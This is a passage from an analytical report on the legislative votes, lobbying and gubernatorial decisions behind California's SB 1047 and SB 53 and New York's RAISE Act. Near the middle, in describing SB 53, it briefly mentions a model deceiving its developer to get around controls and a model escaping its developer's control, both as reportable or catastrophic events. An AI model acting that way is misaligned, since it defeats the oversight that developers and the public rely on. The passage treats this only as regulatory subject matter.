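
Between the Senate's two floor votes, the bill lost only two ayes, while the number of noes rose by eight. LegiScan shows seven senators with no vote recorded in May, so most of the new noes probably came from this group. The floor totals do not give party affiliations, but Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* shows that in the Senate Appropriations Committee on 16 May, all five Democrats voted yes and neither Republican voted. Republican senators may therefore have expressed their opposition by not voting in May and by voting no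 in August.

### Why the Assembly has two tallies

News reports on 28 August gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, with 41 the minimum needed to pass, but the official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) is 48 to 16. The vote took place between 3.33 and 3.48 that afternoon, and Ghaffary's story with the lower figure appeared about an hour and a half later.

The counts probably differ because the Assembly lets members add votes later in the day, though neither the Journal nor the news reports confirm this. If 41 to 9 was the count when the presiding officer announced the result, seven members later joined each side. They had probably not voted before, because the Journal lists switched votes separately and shows none for SB 1047. For another bill that day, it records that Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, changed her aye to a no.

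On this reading, 29 of the 79 sitting members had not voted when the bill passed. Seven of them then voted for it at no risk, but another seven voted against it even though they could no longer stop it. The Journal does not give times for individual votes, so the late voters cannot be identified. A count of exactly 41 also does not prove that Wiener had no votes to spare, since some supporters may have been waiting to see whether he needed them.

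### Who withheld support

The Journal lists members by name without their parties. Sorting the names by party gives this breakdown, with one of the 80 seats vacant.

| | Yes | No | Not voting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| All members | 48 | 16 | 15 | 79 |

The two Republicans who voted for the bill were Devon Mathis, who spoke for it on the floor, and Marie Waldron. The Democrats who voted no were Irwin, Jasmeet Bains, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Bains usually withholds her vote while an author can still fix a bill, but by 28 August it was too late to fix this one.

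Of the Assembly's 62 Democrats, seven voted against SB 1047 and nine did not vote, so a quarter of them did not vote for a Democratic senator's bill. At the usual rates that CalMatters found, 62 Democrats would cast fewer than one no vote on a bill, and about three would not vote.

Of the 15 members who did not vote, 13 (seven Democrats and six Republicans) have recorded votes on both the housing bill just before SB 1047 and the product-safety bill just after it. Members can also add votes to those bills later, so this doesn't prove that they were in the room, but it is unlikely that all 13 had stepped out for the same quarter of an hour. One of them, Stephanie Nguyen, was presiding at the time and had voted on other bills from the chair that afternoon.

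The vote was also unusual compared with those around it. The 14 roll calls just before it in the Journal and the seven just after each had at least 61 ayes, enough to override a veto in the Assembly. Three of those bills were about AI, and nobody voted against them. SB 926, on sexually explicit deepfakes, passed by 75 to 0 and SB 942, on identifying AI-generated content, by 73 to 0, and Newsom signed both. SB 892, which set standards for the state's AI contracts, also passed by 75 to 0.

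Lawmakers' attitude to Wiener himself cannot explain the gap, because all 60 Democrats who voted on his health data bill, SB 957, earlier that afternoon voted yes. Seven of those 60 later voted no on SB 1047, and another seven did not vote on it. Some of these 14 were willing to regulate AI in other ways. Irwin wrote a bill requiring companies to publish information about their training data, and Wendy Carrillo, who did not vote on SB 1047, wrote one requiring labels on political advertisements altered with AI. Newsom signed both bills.

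SB 1047 passed the Senate with a majority large enough to override a veto, but its 48 ayes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 needed. Six of the nine Democrats who did not vote could have made up the difference, but they would have had to openly defy the governor over a bill they had declined to support when its fate was undecided.

### What lawmakers could know about Newsom

Senators first voted on the bill in May, more than three months before it reached the governor. They knew that the Assembly might amend it or let it die, and that they would have to vote again on any amended version. A senator with doubts could therefore vote yes without expecting that text to become law. The 32–1 vote is better evidence that senators were willing to keep the bill moving than that they supported it as a finished law.

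Newsom had not announced a position when the Legislature passed the bill in August. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear whether he would sign, and his spokesperson said only that he would evaluate the bill when it arrived. Wiener later told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with Wiener's office while the bill went through the two chambers. Newsom's staff may still have given private warnings to legislative leaders or other members.

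By the time the bill passed, eight Democratic members of Congress, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, had written to urge Newsom to veto it. They warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, had called the bill "more harmful than helpful", and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed it. Legislators could reasonably have thought this opposition made a veto more likely than usual, but they could not have been sure of one.

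Newsom's best-known comments came after the votes, on 17 September, at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco. He said the bill had "created its own weather system" and that he wanted regulation "that supports risk-taking, but not recklessness". In an interview that month, he said the decision on a bill like this one could depend on how persuasive the last caller was. Both remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. If he was still undecided in September, members who voted in August could not have known he would veto it, though he may have wanted to seem open-minded while both sides were lobbying him.

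### The lobbying before the veto

The bill formally reached Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to decide. The companies had started campaigning against it much earlier. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists to work on it. Meta also opposed it, as did trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which released an AI-generated rock song calling for a veto.

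OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules for frontier models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that different laws in different states would slow innovation and weaken America's position. Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own but thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the House science committee had recently advanced nine AI bills, but KQED reported that no committee had approved anything similar in scope.

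AI companies disagreed about the bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he did not formally endorse it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, announced his support that month, saying that backing the bill was a hard choice and would upset some people. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argued that companies competing for profit could not be trusted to judge the safety of their own models. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry, including Mark Hamill, J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

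Supporters also cited opinion polls. In a press release from Wiener on the California State Senate's website, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the "vast majority" of Californians supported the bill. According to the same release, tech workers were even more likely to favour it. Few respondents will have read a bill about computing thresholds, so their answers depend on the pollster's short description. Support is likely to be higher when that description mentions safety tests to prevent mass deaths than when it mentions new costs for Californian companies. The polls are therefore weak evidence of how much pressure lawmakers felt from voters, who may not have known that the bill existed.

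### The veto message and the replies

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. He argued that it sorted models by size and cost, when the danger depends on where and how people use them. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it ignored smaller, specialised systems, and that it put strict requirements on large models even when they performed simple tasks. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

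A test based on use works well for some dangers, since a small program that controls medical equipment may need closer supervision than a large one that writes advertisements. But the harms SB 1047 addressed came from what a general-purpose model could help anyone do. If a model can guide a user through making a chemical weapon, the danger is the same whoever else uses it. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms and that powerful models could make it easier.

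Newsom's test also has a timing problem. The bill required developers to take precautions before training, when they know the budget and the computing power but not all the ways customers will use the model. Size and cost are crude measures of danger, but they are available at that point. The bill also had developers write one safety protocol for the whole model rather than meet separate standards for each simple task, even if most users only wanted help with emails.

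Newsom's argument about cheap models was better. If training becomes more efficient, a model that costs less than $100 million may eventually match the abilities of one that now costs more. Starting in 2027, the bill would have let regulators change the computing threshold, but the Assembly privacy committee's staff noted in June that only the Legislature could change the $100 million figure. But this is a reason to widen the law, and the veto left developers of both large and small models without the bill's safety duties. It also blocked the shutdown requirement, which Newsom himself returned to in 2026.

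Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity" and a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations. Lofgren welcomed it and told KQED that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government. Newsom, who had signed 17 bills on generative AI that month, did not present the veto as a rejection of regulation and promised to work with lawmakers the following year with the help of an expert group. On the day of the veto, he signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency services office to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure.

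Some observers doubted that Newsom's veto message gave his real reasons. Most people who had urged him to veto the bill wanted less state regulation, yet he criticised it partly for covering too few models. Marcus thought the largest technology companies had become so rich and powerful that few American politicians would confront them. KQED noted speculation that a governor with national ambitions might not want to make enemies among people profiting from AI. The political scientist Thad Kousser was less cynical. He said that few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's effects, and that a veto may have seemed the safer choice with so many people in the industry warning of harm.

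None of these accounts is based on inside knowledge of how Newsom decided. His objection to size-based rules may have been sincere even if the lobbying made him more receptive to it. The criticism also doesn't show how he would have treated a bill that addressed his objection. A broader bill would have covered more companies and probably attracted more opposition.

### What SB 1047 says about the expected-veto explanation

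Lawmakers had too little warning of a veto for this to be a clear case of voting yes because they expected one. Under the method Gilmour used for presidential vetoes, SB 1047 would be among the minority of bills where the executive's intentions were unclear. The member in the earlier numerical example would vote yes only if the chance of a veto were at least 60 per cent, and Newsom vetoed about 18 per cent of late-session bills that year. The letters from Congress may have raised the chance of a veto, but they would have had to more than triple it.

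The Democrats with doubts also had safer choices than voting yes, and many took them. Nine did not vote and seven voted no. If Assembly members had generally relied on the governor to veto the bill, more of these 16 would probably have voted yes to stay on good terms with its backers. Some of the 46 Democrats who voted yes may still have been counting on a veto, which the roll call cannot rule out. Their votes could have decided the outcome, since the bill received 48 ayes and would have failed by one vote with eight fewer.

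The Senate voted on the bill twice, which makes for a better comparison, but the text changed between the votes. Opposition rose even though the text had become milder in several respects, so Wiener's concessions did not win over the remaining opponents. More intense lobbying or a firmer Republican position could plausibly explain the rise. The governor did not publicly threaten a veto between the two votes, so the votes are not evidence of how senators would have reacted to a threat.

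FastDemocracy and BillSponsor both list the bill's last action as consideration of the veto pending, with no override vote after it. Overrides were almost unheard of in California, and the bill had never had enough votes in the Assembly for one, so even its sincere supporters had little reason to try.

Cameron's theory that vetoes result from uncertainty about what the executive will accept fits these events better. Wiener had negotiated with Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz, other large technology companies and Stanford professors, and had changed the bill in response to criticism. By his account, Newsom had taken no part in those talks, so Wiener had to guess at the governor's terms until the veto message arrived.

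## California's SB 53: a bill written to be signed

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, about three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. For its first six months, the bill dealt mainly with a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. Wiener added safety duties for AI companies in July, after a group of experts published advice that Newsom had requested. Lawmakers cut those duties back before the final votes in September, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

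### The governor's working group

In his veto message, Newsom had left room for another bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any law to be based on "empirical evidence and science", and commissioned a report on how to write one.

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report on 17 June 2025. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September,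 legislative staff compared the report with the bill.

The group advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. It wanted developers to disclose their models' risks and the steps they take to reduce them, and cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a warning. The group also suggested requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It added that whistleblower protection might cover dangerous conduct that breaks no law.

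SB 53 followed this advice fairly closely, with two important exceptions. The group had stressed independent evaluation of safety, but the final bill required no outside audits. The group had also cautioned against using company size to decide who must comply, because a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. The final bill still reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

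The governor also influenced the bill more directly. When Wiener presented SB 53 to the Assembly's privacy committee, he began with the veto of SB 1047 and then immediately discussed the veto message, a CalMatters transcript shows. On the day of the signing, he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" in a statement included in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Lawmakers last amended SB 53 on 5 September and cannot change a bill after passing it, so this work must have come before the final votes. Wiener did not specify which changes the administration had wanted. He said the governor's office had stayed out of the talks the year before.

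### What lawmakers cut between July and September

The version of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved in July was already much milder than SB 1047. Lawmakers then narrowed it again "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee.

| | July version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
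| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |

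The amendments also barred cities and counties from writing rules for frontier models, and reduced the number of incidents that companies must report. Under the final text, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. However, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody is harmed, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

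The new revenue threshold moved some companies into a lighter set of rules. A developer with $300 million in revenue, for example, would have counted as large in July but no longer does. Like any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it must still report critical incidents, protect certain employees who act as whistleblowers, and publish a short report with each new model. Its report need only cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

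### What the law requires, and what it leaves to the companies

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it deals with catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

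The framework has to address ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

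The law holds each company to its own framework and sets no safety standard that every framework must meet. A company can comply by promising little and doing little, but if it promises outside testing before each release, it must carry out that testing or risk a fine. It can change its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that have made the most demanding promises therefore face the strictest obligations, which could discourage them from promising more.

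SB 53 omits most of SB 1047's direct restraints. It does not require a shutdown capability, safeguards before training or yearly outside audits, and it does not ban risky releases. It also does not create a Board of Frontier Models or require companies that rent out computing clusters to check their customers.

SB 53 also reduced liability. SB 1047 set maximum fines as a percentage of a model's computing costs, so a model with $100 million in such costs could have brought a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, for failings such as not publishing a required document, not reporting an incident or not following the company's own framework. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. Newsom had written in his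 veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". SB 53's penalties are clear and enforceable, but they are hardly severe for companies with that much revenue.

### Who lobbied, and what they could expect from Newsom

Anthropic gave SB 1047 only qualified approval, but it formally supported SB 53. In its letter to lawmakers, the company praised the working group's principle of "trust but verify" and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It wrote that SB 53 would put into law what it and other leading developers already did. It also argued that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which already publishes its safety policy and so gives up little when its rivals have to publish theirs.

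Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. The state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and the University of California supported it. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it further. OpenAI and Meta, which had both opposed SB 1047, were not among the registered opponents, although trade groups can speak for their members.

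In a joint letter, the last three trade groups acknowledged that recent amendments had improved the bill. Their first complaint was that it left out small developers of dangerous models, and they quoted the governor's own experts in support. Addressing that complaint would have broadened the bill. They also thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They objected as well to the quarterly reports on internal use and to special whistleblower rules for one industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were less than a week old.

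Lawmakers had good but indirect reasons to think Newsom would sign. Wiener had built the bill on a report the governor commissioned, and those close to the negotiations knew the administration was taking part. Still, in the week after the session ended, MultiState treated the decision as open in *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) and expected a "replay" of the debate over SB 1047. The bill reached Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it six days later, saying it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive.

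### Which votes were on which text

The vote totals below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Vote in 2025 | Main content of the text | Ayes | Noes | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 28 May | Public computing and whistleblowers | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Assembly privacy committee, 16 July | Safety duties, with audits from 2030 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Assembly, 12 September | Narrower safety duties, no audits | 59 | 7 | 14 |
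| Senate concurrence, 13 September | Same text as the Assembly | 29 | 8 | 3 |

The Senate voted unanimously, 37–0, for SB 53 in May, but the bill almost certainly did not yet contain frontier safety duties, so the vote does not show support for them. At the start of July, FastDemocracy's *CalCompute* (2025) still listed the bill as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", after the proposed public computing cluster. Wiener amended it on 8 July, and its later title refers to AI models and large developers.

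All ten Republican senators voted yes in May, and the three senators with no recorded vote were Democrats, according to the names in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) confirms that the final vote in September was 29–8, so at least five senators must have switched from yes to no. Probably all eight opponents had switched, if they were Republicans, as the opponents in the Assembly were. The Senate had passed SB 1047 by 30–9 a year earlier, so the much milder SB 53 received one fewer aye. The comparison is rough because an election had replaced some senators in between.

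The first reported Assembly count was 45–7, in a Senate floor analysis that noted the roll call was not yet available. The official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) is 59–7. If 45–7 was the tally when the presiding officer announced the result, 14 members added an aye afterwards and nobody added a no. The late ayes would have raised the majority to the size needed to override a veto, without affecting whether the bill passed. If the 41–9 count for SB 1047 was also the tally at the announcement, SB 53, the milder bill, had only four more ayes than its predecessor at that point, compared with 11 more in the final record.

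The official roll call shows that no Democrat voted against the bill; 55 of the 60 voted yes and five did not vote. Four Republicans voted yes, seven voted no and nine did not vote. Republicans were more united earlier that night, when all 20 voted against another Wiener bill, on transport.

### Members who voted on both bills

Fifty-five of the Assembly members who sat in August 2024 were still in office in September 2025. The table compares their votes as recorded in the two Journals of the California State Assembly.

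| Vote on SB 1047 | Yes on SB 53 | No on SB 53 | Not voting on SB 53 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| No | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Not voting | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 2 | 13 | 55 |

Some surnames appear in both years but belong to different people. The Garcia of 2025 is a new member, as are Celeste and Michelle Rodriguez. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the Rodriguezes' first names.

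Nine members who had not voted for SB 1047 voted for SB 53. Diane Dixon, Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Kate Sanchez and Avelino Valencia had voted against SB 1047, while Tasha Boerner, Stephanie Nguyen, Liz Ortega and Sharon Quirk-Silva had not voted on it. Dixon and Sanchez are Republicans, and the other seven are Democrats. Ortega's change may mean little because she was probably away for the SB 1047 vote. She also had no recorded vote on the bills just before and after it.

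Three Democrats moved the other way, from voting yes on SB 1047 to not voting on SB 53: Jesse Gabriel, Tina McKinnor and James Ramos. McKinnor also had no recorded vote on the bills just before and after SB 53, so she may have been out of the room. Gabriel and Ramos voted on both of those bills. Even so, at the usual rate of missing votes, one or two of the 34 Democrats who had backed SB 1047 would have no recorded vote on an ordinary bill.

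Opposition fell more than support rose. Of the 12 returning members who had voted against SB 1047, two voted against SB 53 and five voted for it. The other five, including Jasmeet Bains, the only Democrat in that group, did not vote.

New members also helped the bill. Ayes rose by 11, from 48 for SB 1047 to 59 for SB 53, and returning members account for only six of these. The 24 members who left after 2024 had cast 14 ayes for SB 1047, while the 25 newcomers cast 19 for SB 53. Nearly half of the increase therefore did not come from anyone changing their mind.

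Legislators who did change their votes may have done so because the text was milder, because the governor was more likely to sign it, or because a leading AI company was now asking for it. Irwin might have welcomed the disclosure rules, followed the governor's lead or met less resistance from industry.

The 31 members who voted yes both times did not necessarily want SB 1047 to become law. Some could have been counting on a veto in 2024 and still have had no reason to switch when a signature became more likely, because SB 53 was milder. Suppose a member gave SB 1047 a 60 per cent chance of becoming law and SB 53 a 90 per cent chance. The expected loss from voting yes would stay the same if the loss from the law itself fell by a third (0.6 × 3 = 0.9 × 2). For most members who disliked the first bill, SB 53 probably cut that loss by more than a third, which made voting yes easier.

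### A compromise, or restraint given away early?

SB 53 was arguably the compromise that made a law possible. It requires companies to report incidents to the state and to publish frameworks and follow them, and it protects some employees. Its quarterly summaries cover models that a company uses internally and may never release, which the working group also thought needed oversight. A second veto would have left all of this voluntary, and Wiener had little reason to risk one for provisions that Newsom had already rejected.

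The compromise explains the loss of the audits less well. They were in the July text, they matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and they would not have begun until 2030. Newsom could have cited his own experts if he had signed them into law. The $500 million revenue threshold is equally hard to trace to the report, since the experts had warned against thresholds of that kind. It is also hard to square with the governor's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. The signed bill dropped the condition about training cost, but it kept the 10²⁶ compute threshold and limited its main duties to companies above the revenue threshold.

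Wiener probably did not need these concessions to get the bill through the Legislature. A far stricter bill had passed both chambers the year before, and the July version of SB 53 had passed its committee without a no vote. He more likely made the concessions to win the governor's signature or to soften industry opposition. It is unclear how much the governor asked for and how much lawmakers gave up because they guessed he would want it.

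On balance, the evidence supports both readings, for different parts of the bill. Lawmakers dropped SB 1047's direct controls in response to a real veto. Some of the later cuts look more like concessions they made before anyone had shown that the governor would refuse the stronger provisions. A stronger bill might still have failed, but lawmakers did not try one.

### The predictions

The expected-veto explanation predicts that support for an unchanged bill would fall as a signature became more likely. Support in the Assembly rose instead, but the text had changed a great deal, so the rise does not refute the explanation. The only returning members who moved in the predicted direction were three Democrats who stopped voting yes, and at least one of them could have missed the vote for unrelated reasons.

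The members who moved to yes are easier to explain. Nine Democrats who had withheld support from SB 1047 returned in 2025, and seven of them voted for SB 53. They had declined to vote for the first bill, so they had not relied on Newsom to stop it. A weaker text, a friendlier governor or both then made a yes vote acceptable. The Senate votes are harder to explain. Republicans there had supported the May version, but by September the bill had gained safety duties and was more likely to be signed. Either change could explain the new no votes.

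Lawmakers removed the audits and larger fines from the July version a week before the Assembly voted, and neither chamber held a floor vote on that version. Such a vote would have been a more useful test if the governor had first signalled that he would sign the bill with those provisions. Members who wanted credit for regulating AI without the provisions would have had to choose between accepting them and voting against the bill.

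## New York's RAISE Act: a large majority and a rewrite after passage

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's final votes on SB 53. The New York bill was stricter. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, a restriction Wiener left out of SB 53 after Newsom's veto. Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, only after its sponsors agreed to replace the text with one based largely on California's law. Lawmakers passed the weaker replacement in early 2026.

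### What lawmakers passed

Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores wrote in a memo that AI companies should be required to have a safety plan, get a third party to review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks.

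Lawmakers removed the independent audits and the whistleblower protections before they voted on the bill. The version of 3 June, published by the New York State Senate, still required a yearly independent audit and protected employees and contractors who warned the attorney general about dangerous activities. The next version, which Plural Policy's *S 6953* dates to 9 June, dropped both provisions, and lawmakers passed it three days later. According to MultiState, Bores's office believed that existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did. Lawmakers made both cuts six months before the bill reached the governor.

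The bill as passed covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered some "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. In the 3 June version, the harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with little human intervention and committing what would be a serious crime.

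Before releasing a model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and keep records of its tests. It could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company would judge the risk first, but the attorney general could sue if she disagreed. The law firm Willkie (2025) noted that she could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, depending on severity, as well as an injunction. A judge could therefore have ordered a company to withdraw a model.

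Developers also had 72 hours to report safety incidents, including events that had hurt nobody but provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of a model's weights, for example, could have qualified immediately.

### The votes of 12 June

The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 on the same day its Rules Committee approved it 20 to 0, according to *New York S 6953* from the bill tracker PRIA. The reported Assembly vote was 119 to 22. Both majorities were large enough to override a veto, which takes 42 votes in the Senate and 100 in the Assembly.

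Republicans must have supplied many of the yes votes. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats, so at least 17 Republican senators voted yes, and probably 20 or 21. On two party-line votes that day, the same 21 Republicans opposed 38 Democrats, for a total of 59 senators, which is also how many voted on the RAISE Act. In the Assembly, Democrats held 103 of the 150 seats, so at least 16 Republicans voted yes. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists two Republican senators, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, as sponsors of the bill.

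The Senate took up the bill on the last day of its session. The transcript, New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), shows the Rules Committee sending it to the floor as calendar number 1889 in a long list of bills, between a property tax exemption in Nassau County and a change to the Real Property Tax Law. Senators called the roll on 21 of the bills numbered from 1902 to 1923. Of these, 20 got at least 42 ayes, and 13 got 58 or 59. Many were small local matters, such as one widow's pension application, but they show that lopsided votes were common that afternoon. The RAISE Act's tally resembled those of the tax exemptions around it, unlike the tally for California's SB 1047, which stood out because support was unusually thin for a bill on the floor.

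Still, Republicans opposed some bills. They cast all 15 votes against a bill to fit speed limiters to reckless drivers' cars, and nearly all of the 11 votes against a five-year ban on spreading sewage sludge on farmland. Some of the senators who objected to those rules must have been willing to regulate AI companies.

One likely reason is that the AI bill placed little burden on their districts. Most major AI developers are in California, MultiState noted, whereas every senator has constituents who drive. Gounardes also presented the bill as modest. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2025), he compared using powerful AI without safeguards to letting a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. He called the bill a "reasonable, commonsense safeguard" that would require the largest companies to have a safety plan.

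Members also had reason to wonder whether any state AI law would survive. Andrews noted in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that Congress was then considering a ban on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year version in May, and the US Senate did not remove it until 1 July. A New York senator who disliked the bill could therefore have hoped that either Congress or Hochul would stop it. In the earlier example, both possibilities lower *p*, the chance that the bill takes effect as written.

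### Six months of waiting

Industry critics had begun to attack the bill by the time it passed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it too broad that month and said it could hurt smaller companies. Bores replied that the bill did not apply to small companies, and the text largely supports him. Under the 3 June version, a company became a large developer only after spending more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

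In November, a political action committee called Leading the Future named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target because of his work on AI regulation. The committee had launched with more than $100 million, and its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The money was meant for a congressional race and gave Hochul no direct reason to change the bill, but other politicians could see that sponsoring a similar one might bring them well-funded opposition.

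Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with a text that was almost word for word California's SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that she treated this as her best offer and that lawmakers could not accept weakening the bill so severely. For a time, neither side compromised. According to MultiState, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers rejected the replacement.

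The legislature formally delivered the bill on 9 December, after supporters had waited half a year for a decision. Hochul's ten-day period to act would end on 20 December, and she signed on 19 December. The short deadline put pressure on both sides to agree. Without an agreement, Hochul would have had to choose between a veto and a law she did not want, and the sponsors would have had to gamble on her choice.

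### The president's order

On 11 December, two days after the bill reached the governor, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws, and called for a federal law that would override many state rules.

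The order did not cancel any state law, since a president cannot do that alone, but it made a lawsuit more likely. That could have affected the talks in opposite ways. It could have strengthened Hochul's case for rewriting the bill to resemble California's law, because the federal government could hardly object to one without objecting to the other. Similar texts would also weaken the complaint that companies faced different rules in each state.

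But the order also made a veto more awkward for a Democratic governor seeking re-election the following year, because vetoing the bill that week would have made her appear to be helping the president. When she signed it, she wrote on X that the federal government "doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI" and that she did care, which suggests she saw a political benefit in the contrast.

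It is hard to know which effect was larger. City & State's account of the bargaining does not mention the order. Hochul had wanted other bills rewritten that year without federal pressure, so she did not need the order as a motive. At most, it probably pushed the two sides towards a deal by making both a veto and an unchanged signature less attractive.

Both the sponsors' text and the final version cover only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. MultiState thought this limit might help the act withstand a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from placing excessive burdens on trade between states. SB 53 has no such limit.

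### What the rewrite changed

The table shows the main terms. The middle column gives those of SB 53, which Hochul's proposal followed almost word for word, though her terms may have differed slightly.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Proposed by Hochul (SB 53's terms) | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Barred | Not barred | Not barred |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
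| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Harmless incidents that show a higher risk | Reportable | Mostly not reportable | Mostly not reportable |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney general | An existing state agency | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in computing costs | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
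| Distilled models | Covered | Not named | Not named |

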